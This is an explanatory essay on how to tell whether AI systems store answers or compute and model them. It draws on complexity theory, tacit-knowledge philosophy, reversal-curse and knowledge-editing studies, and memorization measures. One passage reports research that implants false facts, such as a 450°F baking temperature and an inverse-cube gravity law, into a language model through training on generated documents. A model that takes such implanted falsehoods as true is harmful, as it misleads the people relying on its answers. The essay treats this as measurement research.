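The stored table in Book C is enormous, but Levesque counts the procedure as addition because of what would happen with longer lists. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, also looks at growth. For a problem of size n, theorists treat polynomial growth, such as n or n², as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as hopeless. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while a table of the products has about 10²ⁿ entries. The convention treats even 1.00000001ⁿ as hopeless and n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ as manageable, but it seldom misleads in practice.

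Aaronson applies the distinction to the Turing test. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging far fewer than 10²⁰ bits, so a table like Block's would pass, which shows that a program could pass in principle. A sceptic has to argue that any program that passed would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, making it little more efficient than the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim in 2011. Since then, language models have held long conversations with a fixed set of weights, which is evidence against the claim.

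Aaronson also discusses a bolder idea, which some critics of Searle have put forward. To converse well, a compact program would need representations of abstract concepts and ways to learn and reason, while a giant table would not. On this view, of two programs with identical behaviour, one has a mind and the other doesn't, because of how their sizes grow. Aaronson calls the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. One can use growth in program size to tell storing from computing without deciding what has a mind.

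Block considered a similar proposal in 1981. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. A defender of the behavioural definition could therefore count sensible replies only if the process that produces them averts such an explosion. Block replied that this condition is ambiguous. If a process must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify as intelligent, because our brains may use methods that would explode on problems longer than the ones we face. If it need only postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly built string-searcher may qualify. He added that anyone who sets a condition on the process concedes his main argument, that how behaviour comes about matters.

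Shieber's figures largely settle the worry about the string-searcher, which can't put off the combinatorial explosion for even a minute. The worry about people remains, and it also applies to trained networks. We can see how people and networks do on problems of the sizes we give them, but we have to guess how their methods would do on problems of unlimited size.

### One program or many circuits

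Computer scientists describe growth more exactly by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform computation. A uniform computation uses one program for inputs of every length, while a non-uniform computation may use a different circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops) for each length.

Addition can be done by looking up the sum in a table or by computing it. A table for 32-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ entries, one for each pair of numbers. A circuit that computes the sum has a small block of gates for each binary digit. The block adds the two digits and the carry from its right, and passes its own carry to the left. About 160 gates are enough for 32-bit numbers, and 64-bit numbers take twice as many. A program that loops over the digits has the same length for numbers of any size.

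Non-uniform computation is powerful because it can use a different circuit for each input length, and no program has to generate those circuits. A designer can wire the answer for each length into its circuit, even when no single program could compute all the answers. Such circuits only store the answers, with one entry per length.

The distinction between fixed and growing programs is central to how *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines intelligence. The paper divides log N by C, where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the total length of the system's description. Outputs are independent if they don't help describe one another. A system "knows" a domain if N grows without bound as the domain grows while C stays fixed.

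The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits by Choi's estimate, 700 for a table of single-digit products and 100 for the rules about carrying. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n, and the ratio 6.6n/800 rises forever. At the other extreme is a table with a reply to every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits, and its ratio is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The adder circuit comes in between. Both log N and C grow in proportion to n, so the ratio stays where it is, and Choi concludes that an n-bit adder computes sums without knowing addition. (Choi counts pairs of inputs here. There are fewer distinct sums, but their logarithm also grows in proportion to n.)

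Requiring a fixed description also excludes a machine Block imagines, whose programmers keep adding to the tape forever so that the string-searcher never runs out of replies, however long the test lasts. The machine's description has to keep growing, so by Choi's definition it never knows anything.

The verdict on the adder is less certain because it depends on how we describe the adder. A gate-by-gate description grows with n, but "repeat this block n times" is also a complete description, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If we describe adders this way, the ratio grows without bound and adders count as knowing addition. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform when one efficient program can print every circuit in it, and adders are a standard example. The same trick would reduce policy A's table to a copy of B's rule and an instruction to fill in the entries. Size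 can therefore separate storing from computing only if it means the length of the program as stored in memory. Kolmogorov complexity can't separate them, because it was the same for A, B and C on the open grid.

The definition also uses "knows" generously. A program that repeats whatever it receives has a fixed length and unlimited independent outputs, so by this definition it knows its domain as well as anything could. Choi accepts that the measure ignores correctness, so a system that generalizes to wrong answers may score just as high. This is not a problem if the aim is only to detect storing, since copying is a rule. Aaronson suggests an account of knowledge that is closer to ordinary usage, in which knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method for answering a large and perhaps unlimited set of questions in a reasonable time. This explains how a person can know that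 43 × 37 is 1,591 and yet not know the prime factors of 1,591, since they have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

Policy C is a more serious problem for Choi's criterion. C's map takes n² bits on an n by n grid. If we count the route from each start to each goal as an output, there are about n⁴ outputs, and log₂ N is only 4·log₂ n. The ratio falls towards zero as the grid grows, as it does for A's table, while the ratio for B's rule slowly rises. This seems fair on an open grid, where B produces the same routes with a smaller program. If walls stand on randomly chosen squares, however, no fixed rule can give the shortest route from everywhere, and any policy that does so without sensing the walls has to contain most of the layout in some form. Requiring a fixed program size separates B from A, but it groups C, the only policy with a model, with A's table. Growth rates are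 more informative, since A's table grows like n⁴ and C's map like n².

### One pass, or many written steps

A trained network's set of weights doesn't grow for longer problems, so by Choi's definition, whether the network is memorizing or modeling depends on how many different outputs those weights can produce. That number depends on how people run the network.

A simple network that answers in one pass runs its arithmetic once from input to output, with no loop. Choi argues that a program without a loop can read only as much input as its own length allows, which limits how many different outputs it can produce. The network then resembles an adder of fixed width. A language model usually makes many passes with the same weights. Each pass produces a token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text that the next pass reads.

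Choi illustrates this with a man who can add only single digits but has paper. To multiply 3 by 4, he adds 3 to a running sum, adds 1 to a counter and stops when the counter reads 4. He can multiply 34 by 27 the same way. Longer numbers take more paper and time, but what he has to remember stays the same. A network that must answer at once could therefore be computing without knowing the domain, while the same network could know it if given room to write out its working.

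Real language models fit this contrast only roughly. Even a single pass applies the same weights at every position of a text and can read texts of many different lengths. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text. With 100,000 possible tokens and a maximum length of a million, there are at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ full-length texts, a finite number but too many for any table to hold. Choi treats the infinite limit as an idealization and proposes a practical test. The tester sets a problem too long for stored answers and checks whether each step follows from the previous one by a short, regular rule. If the system were relying on stored entries, its steps would stop making sense when the entries ran out. The test works only if the written steps actually lead to the answer.

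### When nothing beats a table

The ten-by-ten grid has a fixed set of 10,000 inputs. To ask how a policy for that grid grows, we have to define larger versions of the task, which the policy doesn't determine. Aaronson sees the same difficulty with the Turing test, since human conversations are finite and it is unclear what an unlimited test would be. Any finite domain fits into a finite table, so we can use growth to assess a policy only if we treat it as one member of a family of policies for tasks of different sizes.

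Even with an unlimited domain, there may be no short rule to find. A function that answers yes or no to every string of 20 bits can be written as a list of 1,048,576 bits, one for each answer, and every possible list is a different function. Because there are fewer short strings of bits than long ones, fewer than one in a million of these functions has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its list. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits of about 2ⁿ/n gates. Choi concludes that knowing is uncommon.

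Most tasks people care about follow rules, at least in large part, so a program much shorter than a table of the answers can do them. But no rule generates a phone book or a list of capital cities, and a policy that answers questions about them has to store the answers. A program that grows with the number of inputs therefore isn't always a sign that a better one exists.

### Chess endings

Programs also store answers that they could compute, because looking something up is faster. Choi's example is children who learn their times tables so they don't have to add 3 four times to get 3 × 4. Chess endgame tablebases do this on a much larger scale, storing the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds the tables backwards from all the checkmates. It finds the positions where a player can checkmate on the next move, then the positions where the opponent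 can't avoid those, and so on.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred. The sizes below are for Syzygy, a widely used and very compact set of tables.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 0.98 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Nobody has built the complete eight-piece tables, and Lichess' *Op1*, a February 2026 announcement by a free chess site, says they are "not on the horizon". Op1 is a partial set that covers eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way on the same file, except for some very lopsided ones. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. The set has 5.0×10¹⁴ positions and takes up 63 TiB (about 69 TB).

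That is only 1.1 bits per position. Like policy A, the tables contain no inputs. The software computes an index from the position of the pieces, finds the compressed block that covers that index and reads off the value. A table that stored a codeword for each of the 5.0×10¹⁴ positions would need about 50 bits per codeword, making it about 45 times larger than Op1. Op1 is therefore too small to count as a lookup table under the bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, even though it is one of the largest in everyday use. The bound holds for tables that store their inputs, but designers of large tables have good reason to leave them out.

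A short program could give the same answers as the tablebase. The rules of chess and an instruction to work back from checkmate fit on a few pages and cover any number of pieces, but the calculation would take far too long for most positions. FinalGen, a program from 2012, does something like this for endings in which each side has one piece besides its king and pawns, calculating each position from scratch. About thirty years after the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, it became the first software to resolve a famous ending from that match, showing that Black had only one move that would draw. Op1 gives the same result by looking up the position.

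Chess programs often combine the two methods by searching ahead from the current position and consulting a tablebase whenever the search reaches a position with few enough pieces. With Op1 attached, almost all of such a program's length would be the table. Yet its first moves in a game would come from search, because the search could not reach eight-piece positions that early. One can't tell from the length of the whole program which part produced a particular move.

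## One inner cause behind many answers

To find out which part of a chess program produced a move, we have to trace the move to its cause. Philosophers of language faced a similar problem with grammar. If two sets of rules both describe everything a person says, what makes it true that the person follows one set rather than the other? In the 1980s, Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed looking for inner causes that many answers share.

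### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin, and the boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. They all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned it.

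Schoolboys can recite their rules, but native speakers mostly can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky nevertheless held that native speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind, even if another would allow the same sentences. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what could count as evidence for it. The evidence would have to come from something speakers are disposed to do besides accepting some sentences and rejecting others. (He thought it was no use asking them which grammar they follow, because the linguists themselves don't yet understand the question.)

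### A hundred sentences

Evans's "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) reduces the problem to a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence is a name followed by a predicate, such as "John is happy", so there are 100 sentences. One speaker, the list speaker, has a separate entry for the meaning of each sentence. Another, the word speaker, knows what each of the 20 words means and has one rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both understand the same sentences in the same way.

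The word speaker is disposed to interpret "John" correctly. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures and sentences, explains that the list speaker is too, in a weak sense, because ten of the entries happen to agree about John. Evans therefore set a stricter condition, that for each word a single inner state must help to cause every answer that involves it. The list speaker fails this condition, having ten unconnected states for "John" where the word speaker has one.

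Davies turned this into a definition in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a Five per cent Difference Matter?" (1987). Suppose the parts of a theory that give the meanings of some sentences also settle the meaning of another sentence. Davies requires that the inner states that cause a speaker to understand the first sentences be enough to cause the speaker to understand the other one. If this holds throughout the language, the speaker tacitly knows the theory, even if they can't state it.

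For example, "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" contain all the words needed for "Harry is happy". The states that let the word speaker understand the first two sentences are enough to understand the third, even if he has never heard it, while the list speaker needs another entry for it.

### Learning, losing and revising

Answers that share a cause should appear, disappear and change together, which gives three tests.

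To test acquisition, we can teach both speakers an eleventh name by telling them what "Mary is happy" means. The word speaker now understands ten new sentences, one for each predicate, while the list speaker understands one. The word speaker could learn the whole original language from ten sentences that use each name and each predicate once, but the list speaker would have to learn all 100.

The test of loss checks which sentences disappear after damage. If an injury destroys the word speaker's state for "John", the speaker loses the ten sentences containing that word. If it also destroys the state for "is sad", the speaker loses 19, because "John is sad" belongs to both groups. Damage to the rule of combination removes all 100. The list speaker could lose exactly the ten John sentences by chance, but this would be a remarkable coincidence, because only 20 of the about 17 trillion ways to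 lose ten sentences out of 100 remove exactly the sentences that contain a particular word.

In the revision test, both speakers learn that "John is bald" means that John is tall. The word speaker changes the meaning of "is bald", and so also reinterprets the other nine sentences with that predicate. The list speaker corrects only the one entry and still misunderstands "Harry is bald". The wall in the grid showed the same difference between policy C's map and policy A's table.

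Davies added revision to his definition because he found a case that passes the test of loss for the wrong reason. He imagined a brain with 100 compartments, each storing the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a square, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients flow along the rows and columns. If something blocks John's row, all ten sentences about John disappear together. The brain still stores only a list, because the nutrients keep the entries alive but carry no information about what they mean, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged.

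*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, questions whether revision settles the matter, since someone might devise an equivalent of the nutrient story for it. One candidate is a list whose owner corrects every related entry after each change. But the owner needs knowledge of the words to work out which entries are related and what they should now say. The answers therefore still share a cause, but it acts when the list changes rather than when the speaker answers.

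### From one answer to a hundred

Many structures lie between the list speaker's and the word speaker's. The philosophers discuss one with no separate rule of combination, in which each predicate has its own instructions for combining with a name. A theory of this speaker has 20 statements instead of 21, which is the five per cent difference in Davies's title. We can distinguish this speaker from one with a separate rule by how they revise. The one with the rule can change how names and predicates combine in all 100 sentences by changing that rule, while the other has to change the instructions for all ten predicates. Another speaker might have two states for "John", each used with five of the predicates, or might understand most sentences word by word and a few as fixed idioms.

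The criterion is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how many answers each inner state helps to cause. The number is one for the list speaker, five for a speaker with two states per name, ten for the word speaker's names and predicates, and 100 for the rule of combination. It can also differ between parts of the same policy. A chess program uses the same search code to choose moves in countless positions, but its endgame tablebase stores each result in a separate entry.

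These numbers don't depend on program size. If the word speaker also carried a million-page phrase book and never opened it, the program would be enormous, but its answers would have the same causes. Compressing the list wouldn't give its entries anything in common if the speaker unpacked it before use. The numbers also help distinguish policy C from A's table, which Choi's measure grouped together. Each square on C's map affects the routes between many pairs of positions, whereas each entry in A's table gives the answer for only one pair.

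The criterion doesn't separate C from B, however, because B's rule is also a shared cause. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines a person who carries a spare heart and predicts other people's heart rates by experimenting on it. The heart's size and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of predictions, so changing either one alters those predictions together. Heal concludes that, by Evans and Davies's standard, this person has a tacit theory of hearts. An inner working copy therefore meets the criterion just as a set of rules does. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports a related worry from the philosopher Crispin Wright that a shared cause may show only that the speaker is sensitive to a word's form, not that the speaker attaches a meaning to it.

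Quine's doubt also returns if the tester can only talk to the system. Block's string-searching machine has entries for conversations in which someone announces that "bald" now means tall, and its recorded replies take account of the announcement, so it would seem to revise ten sentences at once. To rule out such a machine, the tester has to watch the system learn, or damage or alter its workings. Researchers mostly have to wait for injuries to study people this way, but they can alter networks deliberately, for instance by disabling a circuit that a small network uses for all its sums, or by overwriting a network's inner record of a board game.

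Almost every weight in a typical network has some effect on almost every answer, so finding a shared cause is not enough to show internal modeling. As the nutrient case shows, when one piece of information changes, the answers that depend on it should also change to match.

### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can answer both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could do the same. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on facts about invented celebrities. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description always did.

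GPT-3 did well when a question followed the order of the training sentences. It gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. When the question reversed the order, its scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. The training data also contained other facts in both orders, from which the model could have learned the general pattern, but including them didn't help.

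Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training data.

By the test of acquisition, GPT-3 had no single state that served both directions of a fact. But it could answer test questions whose wordings were not in the training data, so it wasn't storing one entry per question either. Its answers shared a cause across many phrasings but not across the two directions. The models could work out "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, but not when they had learned "A is B" in training.

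*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse, so a fair test needs a relation whose inverse does follow, as "child of" follows from "parent of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates word order from the meaning of the relation in a controlled experiment, and attributes the reversal failure to word order. When the training data included both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had already made large improvements by training models on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

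A model that answers in both directions might still store the fact as two separate entries, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with two training methods that hide some of the words and make the network fill them in. On invented celebrities, the methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% and 45.0%. But accuracy fell to 0% if the researchers never hid A in "A is B", so the network learned the reverse direction only when training required it to produce A from B.

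Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the networks' inner activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. A probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, couldn't reliably distinguish between the change from a fact to its reverse and the change from that fact to another. With one training method it confused reversals with unrelated facts, and with the other mainly with facts about the same subject. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though the probe could have missed a more complicated connection. The entries must still cover more than one way of asking. The networks had never seen the test facts in reverse order, but what they learned by filling in the start of a sentence carried over to a question with its parts reversed.

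### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, often by calculating an adjustment to selected weights. It is a direct way to test revision, because changing one fact should also change whatever follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a set of tests for them. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, RippleEdits contains 5,000 edits with 10 to 15 related questions each, and methods that alter weights handled fewer than half of the ripple effects. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. A sentence in the prompt is a clear example of a shared cause, because rewriting it changes every answer that relies on it.

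*SUIT* (2025) reports results for three weight-editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The questions below are invented examples of the question types in RippleEdits, as *PropMEND* (2025) defines them. They assume an edit that makes Ben the brother of Ada, who is married to Carl.

| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ada's brother? (using her nickname) | 13% | 100% | 100% |
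| Where does Ada's brother live? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is Ben's sister? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Who is the brother of Carl's wife? | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the two better methods, the model's answers reflect the edit every time a question uses another name for Ada, and about half the time when a question continues from Ben. They rarely reflect it when a question starts from Ben, which is much like the reversals that GPT-3 failed, and never when a question starts from Carl. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the same tests on two models that can fill in missing words in any order. A better editing procedure made many more edits succeed. But on the facts that both the older and better procedures changed, accuracy on questions like "Who is Ben's sister?" stayed at 33% in one model and 50% in the other.

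*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how editing one fact in a network can unintentionally change seemingly unrelated facts that lie close to it in the network's internal activity. These facts share a cause that doesn't depend on whether one logically implies another.

A failed edit may reflect the editing method more than the network. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with further training on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that a language model had written as if a false claim were true. One such claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers then had the altered model, Meta's Llama 3.3, write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

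These tests fit Evans's distinction between belief and tacit knowledge. A rat that avoids a food after getting sick from it has only one use for what it has learned. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn their family, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's, since speakers use it only for speaking and understanding.

AlphaEdit did poorly on Slocum and colleagues' tests. The models trained on documents usually applied the false fact even in tasks several steps removed from it, and mostly kept to it when another model argued against it. This shows that new information can spread widely through a network's answers, but it doesn't show that the information spreads from a single state. The researchers generated the documents from a long description that included some of the fact's implications, so the network may have learned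 some of these separately. How far the fact spread also depended on the variety of the documents.

The method worked less well for blatant falsehoods. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text with the same claim and told it to look for errors, it could identify the claim as false.

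## Measuring memorization in trained networks

Changing a fact and seeing which answers change with it can show whether those answers share a cause, but not how much of its training data a network has stored. Researchers use "memorization" to mean stored information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern supplies. There are several ways to measure it, and the same example can count as memorized under one measure but not another.

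### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how much image classifiers can store. The researchers replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a frog might be labeled "truck". No pattern connects these labels to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by storing them. Networks trained with the same settings as for the real labels fitted the random ones perfectly. On new pictures they were wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing.

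CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and a label chosen at random from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Each network had therefore stored about 166,000 bits.

The networks that fit random labels also generalize well when trained on real ones. One explanation was that training finds only simple functions, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a learner with that limit would have got many random labels wrong even in training. Good results on new pictures therefore don't show that a network lacked the capacity to memorize its training pictures. The random-label experiment also doesn't show that a network trained on real labels uses that capacity.

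### Training with and without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score for single examples that also works with real labels. For training example i, it is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained with i gets i right] − Pr[a model trained without i gets i right]

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose we train 100 networks on a set that includes a photo of an unusual parrot, and 98 of them label it correctly. We train another 100 without the photo, and 13 get it right. The photo's score is 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. An ordinary photo of a pigeon might score 0.01, because networks can learn to label it from the other pigeon photos. Feldman counts a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5.

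On the open grid, a learner that fills in a table like policy A's has a leave-one-out score of 1 on each pair of different squares, because the walker stands still without that pair's entry. A learner that has found B's rule or built C's map and search scores 0, because it doesn't need any particular pair. The score can therefore separate storing from computing and modeling, but it can't separate computing from modeling.

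The mean score, averaged over training sets, equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. The networks trained on random labels got 100% on the training data and 10% on new data, so their average score was about 0.9. A network trained on real labels that got 100% and 78% would average about 0.22, so it must have memorized a fair number of its examples.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

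Feldman's main result is that a learner often has to memorize to be as accurate as possible. Photos of birds, for example, show many combinations of species, angle and background. A few combinations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will therefore contain only one example of many combinations.

A set of 50,000 photos may contain only one photo of some type. If that type makes up one in 50,000 of all photos, learning its label will help with about one future photo in 50,000. If it makes up one in 50 million, learning the label is almost useless. Nothing in the set distinguishes the two cases, because it contains one photo of the type either way. When the distribution of types has a long tail, enough single examples belong to the useful types that the best strategy is to learn all their labels, including the useless ones.

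For examples that occur once, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of such examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the frequency we should expect of a type that has turned up exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing the type exactly once, so τ₁ is an average of α weighted toward types likely to appear once.

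Feldman works out a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is at least about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only example of their type. If a learner guessed among ten classes for these examples, it would get about 7,650 wrong, which would add 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest possible error here is about 15%.

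The theorem penalizes wrong answers on the training examples, whatever their cause. Avoiding the penalty requires memorization only if the learner can't work out the labels from the other examples. On the open grid, B's rule gets every pair right without memorizing any. The penalty also nearly disappears if no types have frequencies near 1/n. A learner may have to memorize a wrong label on the only example of its type, because no other example shows that the label is wrong, but memorizing a wrong label on one of thousands of pigeon examples can do harm.

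Experiments support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) developed a way to estimate the scores with less computation, and found memorized training pictures that significantly improved accuracy on similar test pictures. Feldman also cites results for differentially private training, which limits the effect any one example has on a model. This training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers.

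Feldman argues that almost all the networks in an earlier experiment were memorizing, because they fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly but labeled at most 78% of test pictures correctly. The researchers who ran the experiment had concluded that learning doesn't need memorization, because some training techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting their results on real ones.

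Storing and learning can therefore go together. An entry in policy A's table applies to only one input, but a network that memorizes a photo of a rare parrot may also recognize other photos of that parrot. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle rare features in combinations it hasn't seen.

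### Reciting the training data

The most direct test of memorization in a language model is to give it the beginning of a passage from its training text and check whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models recite more when they are larger, when the passage appears more often in the training data and when the prompt is longer. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book from the first few tokens of its first chapter.

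A model can also produce text that it has never seen, most obviously when the prompt contains the text and an instruction to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training passages with controls, which are similar passages that can't have been in the training data, such as Wikipedia articles written after the model was trained. With 999 controls and an accepted false-alarm rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than the tenth most probable control. In one test, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of training passages for ten tokens, but also 1.84% of the controls. About 24% of the apparent recitations were therefore false positives.

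A model's failure to recite a passage is weak evidence that it hasn't memorized it. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, fifty-token passages could count as memorized even if the model had only a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing them, because the controls were even less likely. At that probability, nobody would ever see the passage by asking the model for it.

Recitation and the leave-one-out score can give opposite results. Suppose the same software licence notice occurs 1,000 times in the training data, and the trained model recites it perfectly. If we remove one copy and retrain, the model still learns the notice from the other 999, so that copy scores about zero. Recitation tests whether a user could get the text out of the model, which doesn't depend on how much any one copy contributed. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the leave-one-out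 method to language models because near-copies dominate the text that models recite and can hide the memorization of rare information.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that recitation is a fair stand-in for leaving an example out if a model that had never trained on the text would have no chance of producing it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage but not for a short or simple one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that testing recitation requires only the model and the text, while leaving an example out requires training the model again.

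### Counting the bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in log₂(1/p) bits, so more probable texts take fewer bits. To separate memorization from generalization, they compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents the general pattern. Unintended memorization is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the trained model than with the reference model.

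Suppose encoding a sentence takes 900 bits without a model, 200 with the reference model and 120 with the trained model. The trained model saves 780 bits, of which 80 are unintended memorization and 700 are generalization. If encoding the sentence with the trained model took 210 bits, unintended memorization would be zero, because the calculation uses whichever model gives the shorter code.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and includes the 31-digit answer. If a model reproduces the answer, almost all recitation tests would count the text as memorized, even if the model had calculated the answer. With the compression measure, the result depends on the reference model. Almost none of the answer counts as memorized if the reference model can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, but all 103 bits count if it can't. This dependence is a weakness because nobody has a perfect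 model of the general pattern in real text. Morris and colleagues instead used larger models, or models trained on more data, as the reference.

The researchers didn't need to approximate memorization when they used random data. They trained small language models on N sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random data has no pattern to learn, so any bits a model saves in encoding it come from memorization. As N grew, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off. The researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter (a network's parameters are mostly its weights). Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 in those with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

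The model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. With ten times as many sequences, it could store only about a tenth of the information in each. At the same capacity per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters would need about 50 billion right answers to rule out a lookup table, rather than the 200 billion calculated from its size in memory.

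With real text, unintended memorization rose at first, as it did with random data, but fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, as the models replaced details of individual texts with patterns that applied to many. Predictions for new text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them. The models still recited some training text even when the training sets were very large, but they correctly continued unseen passages just as often, so the researchers attribute the recitation to generalization.

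The texts that models memorized most had the rarest words, which is consistent with Feldman's argument. One model trained mainly on English could reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from a single token.

The capacity estimate also implies a limit on how much large models can store. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. The model could reproduce some passages, but it doesn't have the capacity to be a lookup table for all its training data.

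### Other estimates of capacity

Several studies in 2026 repeated or challenged these measurements. Tan, Du and Feng further trained an existing small model on the same kind of random sequences (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could store every fact in a set of random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). Song and Ye had small networks store random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026).

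| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

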